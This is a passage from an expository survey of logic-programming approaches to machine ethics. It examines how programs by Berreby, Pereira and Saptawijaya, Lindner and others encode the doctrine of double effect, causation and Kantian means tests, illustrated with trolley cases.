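impermissible(A) :- prevents(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                    desirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
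% Preventing a good event causes another good event.
impermissible(A) :- prevents(A, E1), consequence(E1, E2),
                    desirable(E1), desirable(E2).
```

The lines starting with a percent sign are comments that state each rule in words. The program simulates the two actions separately, as follows.

| Time | If the agent pushes the man | If the agent throws the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The man lands on section 2 as the train runs to section 1 | The train moves to the start of the side track |
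| 1 | The train runs to section 2 | The train runs to section 1 of the side track |
| 2 | The train hits and kills the man, and stops | The train runs to section 2 |
| 3 | | The train runs to section 3 |
| 4 | | The train hits and kills the man there, and stops |

After the push, the program derives that the crash on section 2 prevents the crash into the five workmen. Both crashes are undesirable, and the first is a consequence of the push. The rule against a harm that prevents another harm therefore applies, and the push is impermissible. (It matters here that a single event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the train.)

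The program derives that throwing the switch itself prevents the crash into the five. The death on the side track comes later, prevents nothing and causes nothing good, so none of the four rules applies. A final constraint discards any answer set with an impermissible action, so only throwing the switch remains.

The printed trace for the switch mistakenly shows the train also running forward on the main track at time 0, so it is briefly on both tracks. It then disappears from the main track because the run along the side track takes priority. With the opposite priority, the train would have continued along the main track and killed the five even after the agent had diverted it.

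Still, this is better than labelling each killing by hand as intentional or not. Suppose a programmer changes only the description of the track, so that the side track leads back towards the five, as in the loop case. The crash on the side track now stops a train that would otherwise have reached them. The program can derive that this crash prevents the one with the five, so it forbids throwing the switch, as double effect does on a strict reading.

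The two rules about preventing a good event can never apply. They are meant for cases like withholding one patient's treatment so that others can have the drug. Both require the action to prevent an event `E1`, so `E1` never occurs. But they also require `E1` to cause or prevent something, and under the definitions only an event that occurs can do either.

The rule that counts a thing as its own consequence creates another fault. Suppose an explosion kills some civilians and makes a town safe, and the program treats both the civilians' lives and the town's safety as rights. The explosion is then both undesirable and desirable. Since it is a consequence of itself, the program infers that a harm has caused a good event and forbids the bombing, even though neither effect produced the other. Aquinas drew his distinction for exactly this case, in which one act has two effects.

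Proportion has a separate rule:

```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, Bad), consequence(A, Good),
                    undesirable(Bad), desirable(Good),
                    weight(Bad, N1), weight(Good, N2), N1 > N2.
```

The weight of an event is the number of people it involves, and related rules cover goods and harms that consist in preventing something. Throwing the switch passes because it causes a crash that kills one person and prevents a crash that would have killed five. It would fail if the five were on the side track and the one on the main track. But these rules compare events in pairs and never add up their weights. Suppose opening a floodgate drowns two campers but saves five people in a village and one in a farmhouse. The program forbids opening the gate because the two people drowned outnumber the one saved in the farmhouse, even though opening it would save six people in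 total.

### A good that nobody sought

Berreby and colleagues also use the four means rules for the intention condition. They argue that using an event as a means amounts to intending it and that an unintended side effect cannot be a means, so the two conditions are equivalent in a program "unless intentions are explicitly modelled".

One exception is the bystander who throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track. The rules permit his act because the death is not a means to anything. They also make the opposite error of forbidding permissible acts. The following case is not in the 2015 paper, but the verdict follows from its published rules.

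Suppose the man on the side track is an organ donor. If he dies, a patient in a nearby hospital will get his heart. The bystander knows this but has no interest in the patient and throws the switch only to save the five. The program needs two more lines, with `group2` standing for the man:

```
precondition(neg(alive(group2)), transplant).
effect(transplant, healthy(patient)).
```

If the patient's health counts as a right, the transplant is a desirable event. The program now makes these derivations:

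1. The crash on the side track is a consequence of throwing the switch.
2. The crash is undesirable, because it ends the man's life.
3. The transplant is a consequence of the crash.
4. The transplant is desirable.

The rule forbids a harm that causes a good event, so throwing the switch is impermissible because the man's death makes the transplant possible. If the man were not a donor, throwing the switch would be permissible. But his death does not help save the five, and the bystander does not cause it for the sake of the transplant. The death is a side effect of saving the five, and the transplant is a beneficial side effect of the death. The rule therefore requires the bystander to let five people die because saving them would also benefit a sixth.

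There is still a case for equating means with intended harms. A program can trace a chain of events but has no such access to motives, which an agent could easily misreport to get round the rule. In the footbridge case, the harm on the path to the good effect really is the means. The caution of a rule that forbids too much is a weaker argument, because in the donor case that caution leads to five deaths.

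A better repair would require the good event to be one of the agent's aims. The transplant would then be irrelevant, because the bystander's aim is to save the five. But the program would need a list of aims, which someone or something would have to supply.

### The modular framework and its successor

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the program into four models. An action model derives what happens, and a causal model derives what caused it. A model of the Good then evaluates events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. A user can replace one model without changing the others, for instance to compare double effect with utilitarianism on the same case.

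In one example, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die. The program evaluates each treatment twice, first treating helpfulness as good and then treating respect for the right to life as good.

| Treatment | Cured | Die | Unchanged | Double effect, with helpfulness as the good | Double effect, with the right to life as the good |
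|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | forbidden | permitted |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | permitted | permitted |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | forbidden | forbidden |

On the helpfulness view, Alpha fails the proportion condition because it kills more people than it cures. On the rights view it passes, because the program counts each patient who keeps their right to life as a good result, including the 65 for whom nothing changes. Gamma fails on both views because some of the deaths it causes lead to cures, even though it has the best balance of cures over deaths.

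Gamma resembles the donor case, but the doctor is more open to blame than the bystander. Without the transplants, Gamma would cure 20 people and 60 would die, so a doctor who thinks Gamma worth giving must be relying on the organs. The program lists curing patients as the aim of each treatment, but only a rule based on Kant's ethics uses this list. If the double-effect rule used it too, it would still forbid Gamma but would permit the switch in the donor case. These verdicts seem better, although Kamm might say that the doctor gives Gamma because organs will become available, not in order to obtain them.

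The 2017 version repairs several of the earlier faults. It adds up good and bad consequences, so it permits opening the floodgate. It no longer treats events as consequences of themselves, which removes the problem with the explosion. It also attaches times to causal links. The 2015 rules did not require these links to be in chronological order. If a fire set off an alarm in the morning and everyone left the building, a test of the same alarm in the afternoon would count as a cause of the morning's evacuation, because the test makes the alarm ring and a ringing alarm leads to an evacuation.

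But the 2017 double-effect rule no longer accounts for prevention. It covers only harms that cause a good event, and its proportion rule counts only what an action causes. Throwing the switch saves people by preventing a crash, so if the rule were applied to the 2015 description of the trolley, it would count one death against the switch and nothing in its favour, and would forbid the switch as well as the push.

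Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, reintroduce prevention with an improved definition. The 2015 version finds no prevention if one of the other preconditions is missing at any time. If the five workmen stepped onto the track just after the push, they would be absent at time 0, so the program would not count the crash on section 2 as preventing the one that would have hit them, and it would permit the push. In the 2018 version, it is enough for the other preconditions to hold at some later time.

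A second problem is that the 2015 program can count an action as a rescue when there was no real danger. Suppose buffers on the main track would have stopped the trolley before it reached the five. The program still counts throwing the switch as saving them, because this breaks a chain of events that could have led to their deaths and they are standing on the track. It would therefore permit the agent to kill one man even though this saves no one. The 2018 version can rerun the simulation without the agent's action to show that the five survive anyway. However, this check covers only actions and omissions, so it cannot establish whether a collision saved anyone.

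The 2018 paper also separates causing an automatic event from enabling someone else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action, and Pat causes the harm. A means rule that followed only causes would not solve the donor case. It would permit the switch, because surgeons decide whether to operate and the man's death therefore only enables the transplant, but it would also permit someone to murder a man so that surgeons could use his organs. Berreby and colleagues say that their model still handles intention only implicitly.

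### Actual causes and the NESS test

The 2018 paper left open what to do when several causes are each enough to produce an outcome. Even the bottle example is difficult if Suzy's rock shatters the bottle and Billy throws at the broken glass a moment later. If the programmer has listed a shattered bottle as an effect of each throw, the 2015 definition counts Billy's throw as a cause too, because the bottle was shattered after he threw.

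To deal with such cases, Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. A cause need not be necessary for the outcome, since a different set might also have been enough.

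Their definition builds up from single fluents. An event is a direct NESS-cause of a fluent's being true at a given time if the fluent was false before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true until then. Where an event can have more than one trigger, each set of conditions that is fully in place counts as sufficient. The program then works backwards, asking what caused the conditions that triggered each event. Three of the rules, slightly simplified, are:

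```
direct_ness(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E, F, T).
ness(o(E1,T1), h(F,T3)) :- actual(o(E1,T1), o(E2,T2)),
                           ness(o(E2,T2), h(F,T3)).
actual(o(E1,T1), o(E2,T2)) :- ness(o(E1,T1), h(C,T2)),
                              trigger(C, E2).
```

Here `o(E,T)` means that event E occurs at time T, and `h(F,T)` means that fluent F is true at time T. The program derives `initiated` only if the fluent was false beforehand, so Billy's late throw is no longer a cause of the shattering.

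The paper's main example has two factories upstream of a village, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicine. The plant that should clean the medicine factory's wastewater is broken. Waste from either factory alone is enough to make the lake too polluted for the village's waterworks. If both factories start production at the same time, the village would have lost its water even if only one of them had operated. Under Hume's simple test, neither is therefore a cause, whereas under the NESS test both are. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it is the only cause, because the lake is already over the limit when the medicine factory's waste arrives.

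The definition also handles causes that someone has undone. In another example, a man is wired to a circuit with three parallel switches, any one of which can complete it. The first switch starts closed, but someone opens it while someone else closes the second. Then a third person closes the third switch as a fourth turns on the power. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, an earlier definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would count the first switch's original closure among the causes of the shock. Their own definition excludes it because the switch did not stay closed.

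Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives a causal relation exactly when the definition gives one, provided the triggering conditions are in a standard logical form. The proof rules out errors like those in the 2015 rules, where the code did not express what its designers intended. It does not show that the definition captures causation. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the NESS definition is itself faulty and adds a further condition, roughly that some alternative to what happened would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

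The NESS test and counterfactual tests may differ less than these disputes suggest. *AUDITA* (2026), which is about auditing multi-agent AI systems, proves that the NESS test and a modified counterfactual test identify the same causes in a class of models it calls monotone.

Other work has extended the method. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) applies the same causal relations to formal models of argument. Sarmiento and colleagues assume that every event has a fixed outcome, and *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) addresses cases where that assumption fails.

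The most important omission for double effect is prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave to future work. *Éthique et causalité* (Bourgne 2023), a lecture by one of the researchers behind all these programs, treats the rescue as a separate event. Throwing the switch leads separately to `kill(1)` and `save(5)`, while pushing leads to `kill(1)`, which leads to `save(5)`. This gives the right verdicts in both cases. But the description of the world now has to include an event of saving people and state what triggers it, whereas the 2015 program could infer the rescue from the position of the train.

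The means rule in Bourgne's lecture still forbids any action that causes a bad event which causes a good one. Better definitions of causation do not help with the donor case, because the man's death is a cause of the transplant. If the description treats the transplant as an automatic event, the rule still forbids the bystander to throw the switch.

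## Testing for means by asking what would happen without the harm

A better test of whether the man's death is a means in the donor case is to ask what would have happened without it. If he had survived, the trolley would still have turned away from the five, so his death did nothing to save them. In the footbridge case, the trolley would have hit the five if it had not hit the man.

According to this counterfactual test, a harm is a means if the agent's goal would have failed without it. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, state the test for an action with a goal G and a morally wrong effect E: "If not E had been true, then not G would have been true." If this statement is true, the action is impermissible; otherwise, the harm is only a side effect. The transplant no longer matters, because it is not the bystander's goal. But the program now has to work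 out what would have happened without the harm.

### Counterfactuals in a logic program

A rule such as `fire :- lightning` is not enough to determine whether there would have been a fire without the lightning. Classical logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. So if lightning did strike, "if there was no lightning, there was no fire" and "if there was no lightning, there was a fire" are both true. The program instead has to make the lightning false and see what changes.

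Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, do this in three steps, which they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: the program finds assumptions that explain what actually happened and adds them as facts.
2. Action: it forces the harm to be false, whatever its rules would otherwise derive.
3. Prediction: it derives what follows and checks whether the goal still holds.

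The first step is to determine the background conditions. In one example, lightning strikes a dry forest and the forest burns down. If a storm alone explains the fire, there would have been no fire without the lightning. If someone was also having a barbecue, the forest would have burned anyway. If the evidence fits both explanations, the programmer has to supply a way of choosing between them.

The second step needs a way to override the rules. Suppose the program has to make `hit` false. It first adds the condition `not make_not(hit)` to every rule that has `hit` as its head, which changes nothing as long as the program cannot derive `make_not(hit)`. It then adds `make_not(hit)` as a fact, which blocks all of those rules. Earlier events in the chain don't change, and the rules stay in the program, which may need them later to explain its decision.

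Pereira and Saptawijaya built a prototype called QUALM that carries out these steps. It uses the well-founded semantics instead of computing answer sets. This related method gives each program a single model, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined.

### The loop case, step by step

In slightly simplified form, their program for the loop case is:

```
saved :- hit.
hit :- train_on_side, man_on_side.
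train_on_side :- divert.
man_on_side.
```

The only abducible is `divert`. What actually happened is that the trolley hit the man and the five survived, and assuming `divert` explains both facts. The system adds that assumption, rewrites the rule for `hit` and forces `hit` to be false:

```
saved :- hit.
hit :- train_on_side, man_on_side, not make_not(hit).
train_on_side :- divert.
man_on_side.
divert.
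make_not(hit).
```

The program can still derive that the trolley is on the side track, and the man is there too. But `make_not(hit)` blocks the rule for `hit`, and without `hit` the program cannot derive `saved`. The five would not have survived if the trolley had not hit the man. Hitting him is therefore a means, and double effect forbids the diversion.

In the ACORDA programs, the programmer had to label each killing as intentional or not. Here the programmer writes only the causal claim that the collision saves the five. If the first line read `saved :- train_on_side.`, the program would describe the plain switch case. Blocking `hit` would then leave `saved` true, and the man's death would be a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya separate the two bombers in the same way. The terror bomber's program derives the end of the war from the civilian deaths, and the tactical bomber's from the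 destruction of the military target.

One program can cover both kinds of track. In an example from Saptawijaya and Pereira, an agent on a foggy day assumes that the side track is straight. As long as the program contains the fact `foggy`, the collision with the man is a side effect and the agent may divert the trolley. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back, and the same test now shows the collision to be a means. The agent can still defend its earlier decision by citing what it knew at the time. Handling both cases in one program partly addresses the complaint of Berreby and colleagues that every new case needs its own program.

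The method also improves on the ACORDA treatment of triple effect, which required the programmer to describe the loop case again with new endings. Pereira and Saptawijaya now keep the description and ask a second question, whether the trolley would still have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. In the ordinary loop case it would, since he was already on the track, so triple effect permits the diversion. If the agent had to push him onto an empty loop, the trolley would not have hit him otherwise, so triple effect forbids the plan.

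But the program's verdict still does not depend on why the agent acts. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe an agent who pushes a cart onto the loop and then learns that a heavy man was inside it. Triple effect permits the push because the trolley would have hit the man even if nobody had pushed him directly, since the agent pushed the cart. That seems fair to an agent who did not know about the man, but the verdict would be the same for one who knew and pushed the cart to use his weight.

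### Weak completion

In *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018) object that Pereira and Saptawijaya's work on these dilemmas provides no general method and has no connection to a theory of how people reason. They build on such a theory, the weak completion semantics, which they report accounted better for how people reason with syllogisms than twelve rival theories did.

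The weak completion of a program turns each "if" into "if and only if". The household robot's room, for example, is cool if and only if the window is open or the fan is running. Statements that are not the head of any rule stay unknown. Negation as failure would instead treat `awning` as false because the robot cannot derive it. Under weak completion, the robot would not know whether there is an awning, and so could not conclude that opening the window will wet the carpet. If the programmer wants the robot to assume that there is no awning, the program has to state this assumption, which a later fact can override.

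In their version of the switch case, a bystander called Hank can save two people on the main track by changing the switch, but this kills one person on the side track. The program starts from a list of facts about the trolley, the switch and the people, and applies the trolley's movements until nothing more can happen. If Hank does nothing, two people die. If he changes the switch, one dies, and a preference for fewer deaths favors this option. To test whether the death is a means, Hank asks himself whether he would still save the two people if nobody were on the side track, and the program runs again with that change. The two people still survive, so the death is not a means and changing the switch is permissible.

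Pereira and Saptawijaya leave the man on the track and delete only the fact that the trolley hits him, while Dietz Saldanha and colleagues remove the man. In both versions, double effect permits diverting the trolley in the switch case and forbids it in the loop case.

For the footbridge case, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues have the programmer write in a fact instead of using a counterfactual. The fact states that throwing the man down is an intentional direct kill, and it cancels the preference for fewer deaths. Their justification is that his death is a direct effect of the throw. This is close to Kowalski's criterion, which also condemns the bomber who hits a military target. It is not obvious why they needed this fact, since removing the man from the footbridge in the program would have shown that nobody could then save the two people by throwing him.

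They also use directness for triple effect. Changing the switch in the loop case does not directly kill the man, so triple effect permits it. They admit they built their examples by hand, and they list counterfactuals among the points that need a closer look.

### HERA and the but-for test

Other researchers apply the counterfactual test to equations instead of rules. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced a software library for hybrid ethical reasoning agents (HERA). The programmer describes a situation once, in a causal agency model, and can then use HERA to evaluate it by several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect.

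A causal agency model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. Each consequence has one equation that determines when it is true. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give the example of someone who wants to read a book:

```
light_on := press and not bulb_broken
can_read := light_on
```

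HERA counts one thing as a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second becomes false when the program forces the first to be false. If the reader had not pressed the switch, she could not have read her book, so pressing it is a but-for cause of her reading. To test whether the light is also a cause, the program makes `light_on` false and ignores its equation, as if she had pressed the switch but the room had stayed dark. She could not have read then either, so the light is a but-for cause too.

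The test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same result, a well-known weakness that Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have died anyway. Berreby and colleagues rejected Hume's definition of causation for the same reason. In a means condition, this weakness can excuse an agent who has a backup. For example, two footbridges might cross the track, each with a bystander beside a heavy man. The second bystander will push his man only if the trolley gets past the first bridge. The first bystander pushes, and his man's death stops the trolley. If the program sets that death to false, the trolley runs on, the second bystander pushes and the five still survive, so the test does not count the first heavy man's death as a means.

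Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, rebuilt HERA inside a framework for programming agents. The new system, Juno, can adapt its values to the context, and a programmer can have a computer check its behavior across every situation in the model. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a Juno smart home that was supposed to evacuate its residents in a fire. Its equations included these:

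```
lights_on := turn_lights_on
people_can_see := lights_on or daylight
people_leave := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_safe := people_leave or not danger
```

The programmers gave the residents' safety a value of 10. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When there was a fire at night, the house's program ruled out evacuating the residents.

Without the lights, nobody could have seen the way out, so nobody would have been safe. Having the lights on was therefore a bad consequence that caused a good one, which the means condition forbids even though the total value was well above zero. During the day, people could have found their way out without the lights, so the problem would not have arisen.

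Juno had applied the rule correctly. Dennis and Fisher write that they had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect when they built the example, and they doubt that ordinary users would have noticed the problem before approving the system. They are moving towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights, which changes the description of the house but not the rule. The rule is still alarming because it has no threshold, so even the smallest harm can rule out any benefit it is a means to. An absolute ban on killing as a means has serious defenders, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending such a ban on using electricity.

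Dennis and Fisher's means condition also covers every positive consequence, intended or not. In the donor case, the transplant would not have happened without the man's death, so their condition still forbids throwing the switch. To solve this case, the program must also restrict the counterfactual test to the agent's goal, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do.

### From single acts to whole plans

A robot usually follows a sequence of actions produced by planning software, and an action that looks bad by itself may be a necessary step towards something much better. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the counterfactual test from single acts to such plans.

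Each model contains the agent's possible actions, outside events that happen at fixed times, a starting state and a goal. Each action and fact has a utility, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. In the switch model, pulling the lever has a utility of 0. The trolley then advances twice, first onto the track the lever selects and then into whoever is there. In the footbridge model, pushing has a utility of −1 and changes the man's state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". If he is still on the bridge when the trolley advances, it kills the five. In both models the goal is that the five are alive, which has a utility of 5, and the man's death has a utility of −1.

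A fact is a means to part of the goal if two things are true:

1. That part of the goal holds at the end of the plan.
2. There is some subset of the plan's actions such that, if the fact were no longer among their effects, that part of the goal would not hold at the end.

If an action cannot take place in the altered plan, the program skips it and continues with the next one.

The program tests the footbridge plan by deleting "dead on the track" from the effects of pushing. The man then stays on the bridge, the trolley kills the five and the goal fails, so his death is a means. In the switch plan, the five would survive whether or not the man on the side track died, so his death is not a means.

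Lindner and colleagues then define double effect by five conditions, which a plan must meet together. The table applies them to both plans.

| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | met (utility 0) | not met (utility −1) |
| At least one part of the goal is good | met | met |
| No part of the goal is bad | met | met |
| No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | met | not met |
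| The total utility of the final state is above zero | met (5 − 1 = 4) | met (5 − 1 = 4) |

The program can therefore report two separate reasons against pushing. A programmer who agreed with Berreby and colleagues that pushing is neutral would set its utility to 0, and pushing would then violate only the means condition.

The condition on total utility is weaker than it looks, because it counts every good fact in the final state, including those the plan did not bring about. For example, suppose a trolley with ten passengers, none of them in danger, is heading for one man, and the agent can save him by diverting it onto five others. If the model gives each living person a utility of 1 and each dead one −1, the passengers contribute 10 and the total is 6. The deaths are not a means to anything, and the goal of saving the man is good. All five conditions hold, so they permit the agent to kill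 five people to save one. The rights view of Berreby and colleagues permitted the experimental treatment Alpha for a similar reason.

### Why the test deletes subsets of effects

Lindner and colleagues show that the definition must refer to subsets because simpler versions fail. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object becomes visible. The light in the room is clearly a means to this goal. But if the program deletes the light from the lamp's effects, the candle still makes the object visible, and vice versa. The goal fails only if the program deletes the light from the effects of both.

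The program has to try deleting every subset of the fact's occurrences. Deleting them all at once would be simpler, but it fails for a toggle switch. Suppose a light is on, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the plan presses the switch twice, turning the light off and on again. Deleting both presses leaves the light on throughout, so the goal still holds, but deleting only one leaves the light off at the end.

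Even this is not enough when the harms are different facts. The following case is not in the paper, but the verdict follows from the definitions. Two heavy men are leaning on Thomson's handrail, and either alone would stop the trolley. The agent wobbles the rail, and both men fall in front of the trolley and die. If the program deletes either man's death, the other man still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. Wobbling a handrail is harmless in itself, and the total utility is 5 − 2 = 3, so the plan meets all five conditions. The program would forbid the plan if only one man were on the handrail, so killing an extra person makes it permissible.

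Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss a similar case, in which two allied countries both bomb civilians to end a war and either country's killings would be enough to end it. They treat the countries as one agent, so they ask what would have happened if *neither* had killed civilians. The war would have gone on, so the bombing is impermissible. A plan-based test could likewise delete groups of different harms, but it should count only the smallest groups whose deletion makes the goal fail. Otherwise, any harm could count as a means if it were deleted along with a real one.

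Another gap in the definition is that, read literally, it deletes effects only from the agent's own actions and not from outside events. If a programmer modelled the loop case in the same way as the switch case, the man's death would be an effect of the trolley's advance, not of pulling the lever. There would then be no death to delete from the agent's plan, and the program would permit his death as a side effect even though the five survive only if the trolley hits him. The footbridge plan avoids this problem only because its model makes the man's death an effect of the push. The obvious fix is to delete effects from outside events as well.

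The program also considers only harms that still exist when the plan ends. If a robot hurt someone as a means to its goal and the injury healed before the plan ended, the means condition would not detect it. Lindner and colleagues mention that temporary harms can be handled by adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true from then on.

### How hard the checking is

Trying every subset takes time, since a plan with forty actions that each produce the same harm has about a trillion subsets. Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is to check a given plan against different principles, and the difficulty varies greatly from one principle to another.

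Judging the acts alone takes polynomial time. The program looks up the utility of each action and stops if one is negative, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Checking double effect is co-NP-complete. A single subset is enough to prove that a plan uses a harm as a means, and a program can check that subset quickly. But to prove that a plan doesn't, the program may have to rule out every subset. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. All of the difficulty comes from the means condition, since the other four are easy to check.

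Checking a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is harder still. A plan passes only if the agent could not have reached a better state, so the program has to consider every other plan too. This is as hard as planning itself. The same is true for a principle based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot must neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it.

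These results describe the worst case. In practice, a robot could probably check most plans for double effect without trouble, because the number of subsets depends on how many actions produce the same harm, not on the length of the plan. If a delivery robot's thousand-step plan contains one harmful step, the robot has only one deletion to try. A short plan doesn't make the check easier in the same way for a utilitarian robot, which must still look at the alternatives.

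But some of this advantage comes from double effect's weak condition on total utility, which requires only that a plan be good on balance. If a plan had to be better than every alternative, the program would need the same search as it does for utilitarianism.

### Using people without harming them

All of these tests look for harms. Immanuel Kant's rule about means is broader. It forbids treating a person merely as a means and not also as an end, and someone can use a person without doing her any harm. Lindner and Bentzen formalized this rule in HERA. They added a list of people to the causal agency model, along with a record of whom each action or consequence affects and whether it affects them for better or worse. Their main definitions are:

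- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none of its goals harms her.
- An action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects her in any way and is a but-for cause of one of its goals.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

Lindner and Bentzen use two cases to show how the Kantian rule differs from double effect. In one, Bob gives Alice flowers only because seeing her pleased will make Celia happy. Double effect permits the gift, since nobody suffers. The Kantian rule forbids it, because Alice's pleasure is a means to Celia's and is not one of Bob's goals. In the other case, Bob has his leg amputated to save his life. They point out that double effect, taken strictly, never allows a harm as a means and so forbids the operation. The Kantian rule permits it because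 the goal benefits the person who loses the leg. This verdict seems better than that of double effect, which is wrong here in the same way as the smart home.

The rule requires even someone taking a taxi to include the driver's earnings among their goals, and Lindner and Bentzen accept this. They also give a stricter version, in which an action treats a person as a means if any of its consequences affects her, whether or not that consequence helps bring about a goal. This version forbids the bystander to throw the switch, because the man on the side track dies and none of the bystander's goals benefits him. The first version permits it, since his death does not help to save the five. Both versions would forbid pushing the man off the footbridge.

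The first version places no limit on side effects. It would let the bystander turn the trolley away from one man and onto five, because the five deaths would not be a means to saving him. Double effect rules this out with its proportion condition. Lindner and Bentzen add a further principle for a different reason, which is that both versions let Bob walk past while Alice drowns, since ignoring her does not use her as a means. This principle requires an agent to choose, among the permissible actions, the one whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob must rescue her.

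Combined with the first version, however, the new principle gives a worse result in the trolley problem. It counts the people an action's goals benefit and ignores the people the action harms. If doing nothing has no goals, as in Lindner and Bentzen's model of the drowning case, the bystander is now *required* to kill the five. They mention a possible second condition about protecting as many people as possible from harm, which might prevent this. They also admit that they cannot represent one of Kant's examples, the duty not to waste one's talents, since a lazy life and an artistic one may both benefit the person who lives it.

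In the flower case, adding Alice's happiness to the goals of Bob's gift makes the gift permissible, even though every cause and effect stays the same. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty listing the goals of each action, so Juno infers them. The user states the goals of the system as a whole, and Juno treats any of these that an action causes as a goal of that action. This is easier for the user, but it removes the distinction between aiming at an effect and merely causing it, which the flower case depends on. If a Juno robot had both women's happiness among its general goals, every gift that pleased Alice would count as meant to please her, even if the robot had chosen it only for its effect on Celia.

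## Treating intention as a mental attitude with its own logic

Two agents can cause the same effects while intending different ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one does so only to spare the person, while the other has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. A program that checks only causes and effects can't distinguish between the two cars, or between a bystander who throws the switch to save the five and one who throws it because he hates the man on the side track.

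Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention separately from the value an agent places on outcomes, in a logic with its own rules for mental attitudes. Their reason is that an agent can value something highly without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know it is out of their reach.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators for obligations ("deontic") and mental states ("cognitive") to the event calculus. The most important ones are:

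- `K(a, t, P)`: agent a knows at time t that P is true.
- `B(a, t, P)`: agent a believes at time t that P is true.
- `I(a, t, P)`: agent a intends at time t that P be true.
- `O(a, t, S, P)`: in situation S, agent a ought at time t to see to it that P.

P can contain further operators, so a formula can represent one agent knowing what another intends. Inference rules define the operators. An agent knows whatever it perceives and believes whatever it knows. It also knows everything it can prove from what it knows. This last rule is plainly false of people, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend it as a closer fit for more deliberate agents such as organisations.

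Another rule turns obligations into intentions. It has three premises:

1. The agent believes that it is in a certain situation.
2. The agent believes that, in this situation, it ought to bring something about.
3. In this situation, it really ought to bring that about.

In the trolley cases, the programmer supplies the obligation that neither of two people on the track should die, and the program derives from it that the agent intends them both to live. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they supply it because experimenters also explicitly tell human subjects to save the people on the track.

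This rule suits a machine whose intentions all come from its obligations. It can't produce the intentions of the car that likes killing dogs, because no obligation leads to them, so a programmer would have to add them as facts.

### The conditions F1 to F4

An action complies with the principle of double effect if it meets all of these conditions:

- **F1:** The program cannot prove that the action is forbidden.
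- **F2:** The action does more good than harm, by more than a set threshold. The program adds up the values of the facts the action brings about and subtracts the values of those it ends, for every moment up to a chosen horizon.
- **F3a:** The program can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect. F2 must still hold when the program ignores all the other good effects.
- **F3b:** The program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
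- **F4:** The program can prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The second part of F3a improves on earlier proportion rules because it weighs only the benefits the agent aimed at against the harm. In the plan-based version by Lindner and colleagues, counting ten passengers who were never in danger could make the benefits outweigh the harm. F3b is more lenient. Like negation as failure, it treats an intention as absent when the program can't derive it, so an agent with unrecorded bad intentions passes.

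Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state a fifth condition, which their program leaves out. If the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it didn't have to act. A bystander who doesn't aim at the man's death but is glad of an emergency that requires it would fail this condition. To check the condition, a program would have to work out what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is computationally hard. They leave this to future work.

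### Two simulated trolley cases

In both of their simulations, a trolley is heading for two people at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. Each death has a value of −1, everything else is 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Killing one person to save two therefore passes F2, but killing one to save one does not.

| | Throw the switch | Push the third person |
|---|---|---|
| Where the third person is hit | position 3 on the side track | position 3 on the main track |
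| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
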